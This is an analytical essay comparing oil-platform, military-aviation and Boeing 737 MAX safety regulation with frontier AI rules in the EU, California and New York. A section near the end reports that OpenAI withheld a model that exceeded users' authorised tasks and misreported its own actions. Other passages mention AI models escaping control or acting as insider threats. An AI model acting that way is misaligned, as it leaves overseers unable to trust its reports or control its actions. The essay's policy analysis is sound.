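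Over the next few years Britain repealed many of its detailed rules on platform construction, fire-fighting and life-saving equipment. It also abolished the certificate of fitness, which each platform had needed from an approved body such as Lloyd's Register. Operators instead had to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" and have independent specialists verify the equipment most important to safety. Some specific rules remained. One of the most important was a new requirement, introduced in 1989, for operators to fit emergency shut-off valves, because gas from connected pipelines had fed the fire on Piper Alpha.

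The new system centred on the safety case. Under regulations passed in 1992, each operator had to show HSE that it had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, that it was controlling them and that its management system was adequate. From November 1995 it was illegal to run a platform without a safety case that HSE had accepted, so HSE could reject an inadequate one before anything went wrong. HSE also sent inspectors offshore to check whether operators were following their safety cases, and it could order work to stop. The FAA, by contrast, lets an existing charter operator declare that it has an SMS, and verifies this later.

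No British platform has since had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, which is encouraging but weaker evidence for the safety case rules than it sounds. If such disasters would happen about once every 20 years without the rules, there would still be roughly a one in five chance of having none in the 33 years since the rules took effect.

Leaks of oil and gas are more common, and operators have to report them. HSE counted more than 100 major or significant leaks a year in the late 1990s and 61 in 2008–09, the lowest figure yet. The next year there were 85. A rise of that size is about the limit of what chance alone would often produce, but HSE treated it as a warning, and the industry set a target of halving the number within three years. The long decline is consistent with the new system having worked, though ageing fields, new equipment and the shock of the disaster must also have affected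 the number of leaks.

Serious failures also continued. Two men died in a gas release on Shell's Brent Bravo platform in 2003, and Shell pleaded guilty to safety offences. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found wide differences in how well operators maintained safety-critical equipment. HSE had accepted the safety cases for these platforms, and it learned about the neglected maintenance through its inspections.

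### A safety case that assumed safety

A safety case can also fail completely. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before that was meant to find dangers of this kind.

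Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as a matter of documenting this. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence team that had commissioned the safety case. The team accepted the safety case, and an outside adviser supported it without checking it properly.

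Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general. He thought that many had become long, obscure documents that consultants wrote for auditors and that the equipment's operators rarely read. He suggested calling them "risk cases", because someone trying to prove that something is safe will look for different evidence from someone trying to find what could go wrong. He wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter and have people who knew the equipment write them. He also wanted an independent regulator for military aviation, which the ministry set up in 2010.

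### What the better results had in common

Britain repealed technical rules and did fairly well. Canada kept its technical rules but inspected less, and it did worse at finding problems even though its accident numbers fell. On this evidence, replacing some detailed rules with goals is probably safer than no longer checking what companies do. A rule about weight forms has little effect if nobody checks the forms, whereas an inspector visiting a platform can notice a corroded valve even if no regulation describes it.

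The legal power to refuse also seems to matter, but less than the willingness to use it. Transport Canada could suspend an airline's certificate, but for a long time its inspectors preferred to ask for another corrective plan. HSE's position was stronger because a new platform could not start operating until HSE accepted its safety case, whereas an airline kept flying unless Transport Canada acted.

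The people who judge the system must also be independent and know the subject. Nimrod and Jetport lacked independent oversight, since the Nimrod safety case went to its own customer for approval and a trade association oversaw Jetport. HSE met both requirements because it had no responsibility for oil production and had engineers who specialised in fires, explosions and structures. Transport Canada was independent too, but it told technical specialists to become systems auditors while their numbers were falling.

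HSE could also count leaks, and a rise in leaks could warn it years before an explosion. In 2008 Transport Canada had accident rates and opinion polls, but no measure that would show within a year or two whether its new approach was working.

These comparisons have weaknesses. Britain changed its system after a disaster, with public attention and money behind the reform, while Canada changed during a period of tight budgets. A well-funded version of the Canadian approach might have done much better. Inquiries also begin with accidents, so they provide little evidence about hazards that an SMS caught in time. For example, staff at one American air ambulance company file about 2,000 safety reports a year, the company told Vertical, and those reports may have prevented crashes.

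### Questions that already had answers

Investigators could say that the DC-3 was about 1,235 pounds too heavy because the safe weight limit for a DC-3 was already known. They could calculate how many hand brakes the train at Lac-Mégantic needed because the physics of friction on a slope is well understood. In both cases, an outsider with ordinary technical training could show that the company was wrong.

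The British regime depended on such knowledge too. HSE judges whether an operator has reduced risk far enough partly by comparing its precautions with established good practice. It also treats a worker's risk of death above about one in 1,000 a year as normally unacceptable. Oil companies, insurers and engineering societies had written standards for valves, fire walls and gas detectors long before 1988, and operators kept using them after the government repealed some of its own technical rules.

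None of the four cases therefore shows what happens when neither the company nor the regulator knows the right answer. They do suggest that an AI regulator could copy HSE's power to refuse, its independence and its visits. It could also reject a safety case that left 40 per cent of its hazards open, since that takes no special knowledge of AI. But if a developer reported that it had tested a model for biological risks for ten days and found nothing serious, an inspector who thought ten days was too few would have no equivalent of the calculation that produced the figure of 17 hand brakes.

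## What the Boeing investigations show about design approval

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a more fuel-efficient version of a 1967 design, on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. Both aircraft had the kind of design approval that stayed in force throughout Canada's reforms, so the crashes test how much protection that approval gives.

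### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

US law has let the government delegate certification work since the 1920s. Under a 2005 rule, the FAA can give a whole company an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and Boeing received one in 2009. It lets Boeing employees called unit members approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 expert panel review of Boeing, puts the number of unit members at more than 1,000.

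When unit members do this work, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must follow FAA policy. Boeing must give them enough authority and protect them from interference. But Boeing pays them, and a unit member who rejects a test result may delay a project that colleagues have worked on for years.

FAA engineers oversee the unit and make some findings themselves. After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), they concluded that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists on the project, and that some of its engineers knew little about key parts of the aircraft.

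Most aviation authorities use delegation. The practical case for it, as for safety management systems (SMSs), is that the company knows its own product best. The reviewers thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But they found that the FAA knew too little about one piece of software on the MAX to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate.

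### How MCAS got through certification

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. On both accident flights, false readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

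Section 25.1309 ties the permitted likelihood of a failure to its severity, so Boeing first had to decide how severe an unintended activation would be. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated one in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, the difference is enormous:

| Severity category | Limit per flight hour | Failures the limit would allow |
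|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 10 a year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1 every 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1 every 1,000 years |

The government sets these limits, but the manufacturer proposes the severity category, so Boeing could argue that an unintended activation would not be catastrophic. A higher category would also have made it much harder to rely on one sensor, because regulators do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

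Boeing chose the lower rating because it assumed that a pilot who felt heavy control forces would immediately relieve them by adjusting the stabiliser. Boeing took this assumption from FAA guidance, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the crews on the accident flights had not behaved that way. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the tests did not reproduce a faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings. The accident crews had to work out what was wrong while their control columns shook and their instruments showed conflicting readings.

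Boeing had some evidence that the assumption was wrong. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. The staff accused Boeing of concealing the test result from the FAA.

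Boeing also changed MCAS during the project. It first designed the system for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser about four times as far. The joint reviewers found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments to reflect this change or worked out how it would affect a busy crew. Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted, so an FAA engineer would have had to combine information from separate files to understand the system.

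A separate FAA group decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. During certification, MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for pilots, so the training group did not fully understand the system. In a January 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial.

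### An aircraft that followed the rules

The US transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. House staff argued that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

The rule for modified designs was one weakness. Because the MAX was a new version of an approved aircraft, Boeing had to show that the parts it changed, and the areas those changes affected, met the applicable standards, some of which dated from 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this process worked well for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew.

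The reviewers were less sure than the House staff that the MAX complied with every requirement. They questioned how Boeing had applied three of the design standards and asked the FAA to check. They also noticed that FAA regulations required all operating procedures to be in a flight manual that the agency approved, while FAA guidance let Boeing put most of them in a different manual, which the company could change without approval.

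The reviewers concluded more broadly that no set of rules can anticipate every interaction in a complex aircraft, so complying with all of them does not guarantee safety. Lord Cullen had said much the same about oil platforms. But some of the knowledge needed to prevent the crashes already existed. The reviewers found that the FAA had some up-to-date rules and methods on how pilots interact with automated systems, and had applied them to the MAX only partly or not at all. It also had very few experts in that field on its certification staff.

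### Why Congress required both remedies

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, part of which tightened certification. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve new unit members, and it must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates findings on certain novel features.

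The act also required the FAA to mandate an SMS for companies that both design and build aircraft, which led to the 2024 rule. The joint reviewers had suggested an SMS as one way to give a manufacturer a safety team that was independent of its designers and could influence the design.

Certification and an SMS could each make up for a weakness in the other. FAA engineers can't ask about a design change they haven't heard of, but an SMS should make the company reassess the hazard whenever the design changes. It should also give a worried test pilot someone outside the project to tell. If managers ignore the warning because a launch is close, certification leaves the decision to someone who doesn't answer to them.

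The two protections work best together if they fail for different reasons, like the separate control channels on an aircraft. At Boeing, both could fail for the same reason, because unit members and ordinary engineers all had to be willing to give their managers bad news.

### An SMS that few employees understood

In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it expected the actual benefits of an SMS to safety and compliance to be "small". In 2015 it promised to introduce one as part of a settlement over alleged quality and certification failures. The FAA accepted Boeing's SMS in December 2020, although no regulation yet required Boeing to have one.

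The 2020 act also created the expert panel, which spent a year reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducting over 250 interviews. It reported in February 2024 that Boeing's procedures matched the ICAO and FAA frameworks but that many employees did not know what the SMS was for. Boeing tracked how many people finished SMS training but did not measure whether they had learned from it.

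Boeing's SMS manual called for employees to report hazards through an internal website, Speak Up. Many doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently pass the reports on to the SMS. A manager could also end up investigating a complaint from within their own chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to report.

The panel found a similar problem among unit members. Boeing had moved them out of the design teams' chain of command in 2021, which reduced opportunities for retaliation. But the panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and furlough decisions, and some engineers still reported to their old supervisors in practice. FAA staff also described cases in which their managers had overruled FAA engineers and unit members by making agreements with Boeing without consulting them.

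The panel relied mainly on interviews and existing surveys, so it could not measure how often employees kept quiet. Data on whether Boeing's reforms had worked might have helped, but Boeing provided none when the panel asked. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

Unit members still faced pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, even though the unit member considered the aircraft non-compliant. Later that month the FAA returned some delegated authority to Boeing, letting it issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft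 in alternate weeks.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, another version of the MAX, as it climbed through about 14,800 feet. The panel, a "door plug", filled an exit that the airline did not need. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

This time the immediate problem was in manufacturing rather than the approved design. The aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the door plug in place. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), Boeing workers had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody created the required record of the removal, so nobody knew to inspect the plug after it was closed.

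Boeing's instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long and had more exceptions than explanations of when a record was necessary. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing and the FAA dealt with 16 compliance problems involving the instruction.

Boeing had identified part of this problem through its SMS. In June 2023, about three months before workers built the aircraft, Boeing began a formal risk assessment of parts removals because problems kept recurring. The assessment was unfinished at the time of the accident. The NTSB called the SMS "immature" and concluded that it had not identified the risk in advance. That is a little harsh, since Boeing was already using the SMS to assess the right process. But Boeing did not act in time to stop the aircraft from leaving the factory, and none of the production workers the NTSB interviewed could explain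 what an SMS was.

The FAA did no better. Its inspectors carried out 76 audits at the factory in the year to September 2023 and alleged 68 violations, none of which specifically mentioned the removal instruction. The agency normally destroyed its records of violations five years after closing a case, which made recurring problems harder to spot. It had never audited Boeing's SMS, and most of the inspectors who would have to oversee it had no SMS training. According to CBS News, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA.

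The NTSB expects a mandatory SMS with FAA oversight to help. That is plausible, but the expert panel had doubts about the FAA's ability to oversee one, and Canada's experience suggests that inspectors could easily end up checking only the paperwork.

Boeing has also developed a mechanical fix that does not depend on a perfect SMS. Extra devices would hold the plug even if someone forgot the bolts, and workers could not fit the cabin wall until they were engaged. In May 2025, Boeing expected to begin installing the devices on new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA certified the design.

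### Relying on the company, and stopping the fleet

One explanation for the MAX crashes is that the FAA relied too much on Boeing's judgement. Boeing proposed the severity category for an MCAS failure, ran the simulator tests and controlled much of what the FAA learned about the system. In these respects, certification worked like an SMS whose conclusions the regulator had accepted. Because Boeing had put the failure in the wrong category, the official limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours was not applied to it.

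Delegation explains a lot, but the FAA could have made the same mistake without it. The faulty assumption about pilots was in the FAA's own guidance, and its rule for modified designs required too little review of how the changes worked together. More FAA engineers would have helped only if some of them had questioned the guidance.

On a more favourable view, certification still gave the FAA the means to ground the aircraft and demand specific repairs. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days after the Ethiopian crash, and the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC San Diego. Before the aircraft could return to service, Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors, stop it from activating repeatedly and limit how far it could push the nose down. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The day after the door plug blew out, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft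 until airlines had inspected them.

But these powers did not prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual and let the MAX keep flying. House staff found that an FAA analysis in December 2018 had predicted as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. HSToday reported that the inspector general later found that the FAA's response followed its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, but also found weaknesses. Part of the original problem may have recurred during the repair. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the tests of pilots' reactions when the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

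On this evidence, certification was much better at correcting a dangerous design than at catching it beforehand. An AI regulator that approved models based on developers' own tests would probably have the same difficulty catching dangers, and might have less power to correct them. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

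The Boeing cases cannot show how often certification fails, because investigators study crashes and blowouts but rarely the dangerous designs that FAA engineers reject. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, credited certification in his introductory letter with a major role in a record of about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. Although two crashes of one model prove that an approved aircraft can be dangerous, aircraft might still be less safe without approval.

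No one can be sure that a mandatory SMS would have prevented the MAX crashes. It might have brought the test pilot's 10-second response to the attention of someone with authority to change MCAS. But the same managers might also have seen the result, assumed that airline pilots would react faster, and kept the rating at "major".

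## What AI laws and company frameworks require, and against what standard

Boeing put an MCAS failure in the wrong severity category, and investigators could identify the error because the FAA had already defined the categories and set a limit for each. A frontier AI developer can make a similar mistake when it decides that a model's risks are acceptable, and a regulator can show that the decision is wrong only by applying a criterion that the developer did not write.

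The three most important texts are the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Each calls for something like a safety management system (SMS), and each lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU has gone furthest in specifying how to test a model and in giving officials power to act on the results.

### The EU's Code of Practice

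The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act gives few details, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code that developers can follow to show compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. The Commission describes the Code as voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must satisfy the Act another way.

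Every signatory to the Code must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. Under the Code, Calder, the imaginary developer that ignored its model's persuasive ability because persuasion was not on its list, could not have ignored it.

For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case, for example, its tests missed some of the model's capabilities. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Samwald and colleagues did not specify where any tier should lie or how wide the margin should be. The developer can express its estimate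 of a risk as a probability or as a label such as "moderate".

The Code is more specific about testing. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would. They need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field, and enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days. An EU official who thought ten days of biological testing was too short could therefore cite the 20-day minimum, whereas British or Canadian inspectors would have had no such number to cite.

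A developer must normally bring in outside evaluators who do not depend on it financially. If it searches properly and finds nobody qualified, it can go without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also go without them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which means, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. Any model released before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. Boeing benefited from a similar rule when it certified the MAX as a modified 737, although the FAA had approved the older 737 and no authority had approved the older AI models.

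The Code requires a signatory's framework, model tests and risk estimates to be "state of the art". The glossary defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and defines best practice as whatever the developers of such models accept as the best methods at the time. The standard therefore depends partly on what the companies it binds do. A developer will find it hard to defend testing for five days if most others test for 20, but if they all cut their testing, best practice could weaken too. The aviation industry also wrote its own software standard, DO-178C, but the FAA decides whether to accept it.

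By the time it releases the model, the developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and includes its test results, at least five random samples from each relevant test, and any reports from outside evaluators. If the office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The developer can release the model without waiting for a reply, whereas a British oil company cannot operate a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

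The Commission can still intervene, because under the AI Act's timetable it gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let the Commission overrule a developer's judgement, but it would have to argue each case without a published limit on acceptable risk.

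European standards bodies could eventually supply more detail. The Act presumes that companies comply if they follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that those bodies write at the Commission's request. But the Commission's original request, in 2023, was about high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment. The Code is meant to serve until a standard for the most capable models exists.

### California and New York

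California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

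This definition covers the severity of a harm but sets no limit on its probability. Aviation regulators defined a catastrophic failure and also limited it to no more than one in a billion flight hours. In California, each large developer writes its own thresholds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must publish them in a framework, along with its approach to safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and internal governance.

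The developer must then comply with its framework. If it doesn't, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 thus makes voluntary promises legally binding. But the developer can rewrite them, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. California could use this ban against a developer that hid a bad test result, but probably not against one that reported the result accurately and called it acceptable.

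Violations may be hard to find. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warns that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects safety staff from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on what the company has done about those concerns. Boeing also had an anonymous reporting channel, but many employees did not trust it.

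New York came closer to adopting an outside criterion. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an annual independent audit. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and copied much of California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Courts apply words as vague as "unreasonable" in negligence cases, and the original ban would have let a judge disagree with a developer's conclusion.

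The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Before a large developer builds, releases or runs a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the required contents as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a safety licence, registration doesn't require the developer to show that its model is safe.

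New York may add more rules, because the act creates an office within the state's financial regulator and lets it issue regulations. Governor Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It is unclear whether the office could do this by itself, because the act's examples of further requirements all concern reporting and publication. By mid-November the office had opened registration and the attorney general had announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

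The table compares these arrangements with US approval of aircraft designs.

| | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US aircraft design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the hazards? | The Code lists four; the developer looks for more | The legislature | The legislature | The FAA, through standards and special conditions |
| Who sets the threshold? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The FAA |
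| Who chooses the test? | The developer, within the Code's rules on quality | The developer | The developer | The manufacturer proposes it and the FAA accepts it |
| Who decides on release? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The FAA |
| Who can refuse? | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | No one | No one, but the developer must register | The FAA |
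| Maximum penalty for a developer | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | |

### Two thresholds for one capability

Calder's first study found a gap of 12 percentage points between novices who used its model and novices who used a search engine. Suppose that Merrow, another imaginary developer, runs the same study on its own model and gets the same result. Calder's framework now requires stronger safeguards at a gap of 15 points, and Merrow's requires them at 10, so Calder releases its model at once while Merrow spends six weeks building filters. Both companies have complied with SB 53, and both would comply with the RAISE Act.

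Suppose Merrow releases its model without the filters. Calder did the same with an equally capable model, but only Merrow has broken the law. Merrow's lawyers might reasonably advise it to raise the threshold to 15 points, or to replace the number with a word like "substantial". A law that enforces companies' own promises therefore gives them a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks discourages this, since customers and journalists can compare the two, but few customers are likely to read them.

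The Code would demand more of Calder. It would have to justify the figure of 15 points and add a safety margin to its result. With a margin of 2 points, Calder can release the model:

12 + 2 = 14, which is below 15

With a margin of 4 points, it cannot:

12 + 4 = 16, which is above 15

Calder chooses the margin that decides the outcome. But the AI Office would receive reports from both companies and could ask Calder why its threshold was higher than Merrow's. If most developers used 10 points, the office could argue that 10 had become best practice and that Calder was falling short. This comparison may be the best outside criterion the EU has now, but it would stop working if Merrow and the others moved to 15.

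### Words where aviation has numbers

Real thresholds are harder to compare than Calder's and Merrow's, because companies seldom express them in points. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards. Most thresholds described a catastrophic scenario in words, and the companies rarely explained why they had set them at that point. Anthropic was among the most explicit, saying it had loosely modelled its levels on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

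The frameworks also lacked a clear link between a test result and a risk. Calder knows that its model raises novices' scores by 12 points, but to estimate the risk it would need to know how many more people might attempt an attack, how many would succeed and how many victims there would be. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies usually left this step out. The researchers could not tell whether the same level in two areas, such as biological weapons and automated AI research, represented the same amount of risk.

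OpenAI's framework considered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring risks to be measurable makes sense for a company that wants to test against a threshold, but it could also exclude a serious danger because nobody has invented a test for it. This is one reason for a government to keep its own list of risks.

Inside the companies, senior staff decide whether the evidence is good enough. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on some safeguards with the chief executive, and shared plans with the board and a separate trust. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group and a board oversight committee, and Google had an AGI Safety Council. An aviation SMS would also need a named person to accept a risk. The companies' arrangements may produce careful decisions, but they do not give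 the decision-makers a limit set outside the company.

Adopting the international standards would not solve this problem. Under ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, an organisation should set criteria for judging risks, but the standard does not supply any. Ziosi and colleagues also found the standards abstract and slow to change, since the standards body usually reviews each one every five years. The companies were ahead in some respects, such as running quick early tests to decide when a model needed a fuller evaluation, which some did and general standards rarely mention. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. This should make decisions clearer and better documented, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

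Nine months after the Code appeared, researchers were still working out what its central phrase, "state of the art", means. In April 2026 the Oxford institute that published Ziosi and colleagues' comparison released a further study, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. An official who wants to enforce that standard therefore depends on ongoing research.

Some developers let outsiders check their judgements. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions,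 but readers could not check most of the reasons for its conclusions.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. With that access, they should catch more than an inspector who reads a framework, and a public report from them could embarrass the company. But Anthropic can choose the evaluators, and nobody has given them a risk limit to check the company against.

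### Rules that already bind developers

Some underlying rules do apply to developers, most clearly in information security. The Code calls on signatories to encrypt stored model weights with at least 256-bit security, require more than a password for access, and check at least every six months who has that access. They must guard against outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation, and against insiders, including the AI model itself.

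An inspector can check compliance with many of these rules as directly as checking runway markings. A developer may use a different method if it achieves the same objective, much as an aircraft manufacturer may propose its own means of compliance. Samwald and colleagues could write such rules because companies had been protecting valuable files from theft for decades before frontier AI existed. But the rules cover theft and unauthorised access, and even perfect encryption would not prevent a paying customer from using the model to help plan an attack.

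SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave a developer's other legal duties in force, so families of people killed with a model's help could sue for negligence if the facts supported it. A court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care, which is an external standard, but it would probably look at industry practice to decide what was reasonable. The families would also have to prove that the model contributed to the deaths, and the RAISE Act expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but a weaker one for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

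The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model is the strongest part of this reply. It resembles the FAA's power to ground an aircraft more than its power to withhold a type certificate, and grounding proved more reliable in the MAX case. But the FAA could list the repairs Boeing had to make before the MAX could fly again. If the Commission ordered a developer to reduce a biological risk, it would have more trouble specifying when the risk was low enough.

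### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the tasks that users had authorised and one on how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

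OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market because of its own test results. This is good evidence that a company can keep to its own limit when doing so hurts its business, and it counts against the view that safety frameworks are only paperwork.

The decision is weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, because this failure also made the model a worse product. Customers who give work to an AI agent will soon notice if it exceeds its instructions or misreports what it has done, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. But ordinary customers won't notice if a model gives a novice slightly too much help with a pathogen, and most of the potential harm falls on people who never bought the product.

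OpenAI's comparison with the previous model is also a useful limit. Like fixed duty hours for pilots, it is crude but definite. It can stop a developer from releasing a model less reliable than the last one, but it cannot show that the last one was safe enough. A more capable model that deceives people as often as its predecessor may also do more damage.

One cancelled launch also can't show how often companies relax a standard to allow a launch, because they have little reason to announce that they've done so. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To judge whether OpenAI had kept to the limit again, an outsider would need to know whether it had applied the same tests and pass marks to both models.

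State law would not necessarily have revealed the problem. Under SB 53, developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers publish transparency reports when they release a model, so a model they never release does not need one. California would receive a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment if the developer used the model internally, but the public would not see it.

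### Which models the laws cover

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than this, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a LessWrong post, a later clarification confirmed that Anthropic's figure included reinforcement learning, so it seems to match California's method (backslashN, 2026, in *backslashN's Shortform*).

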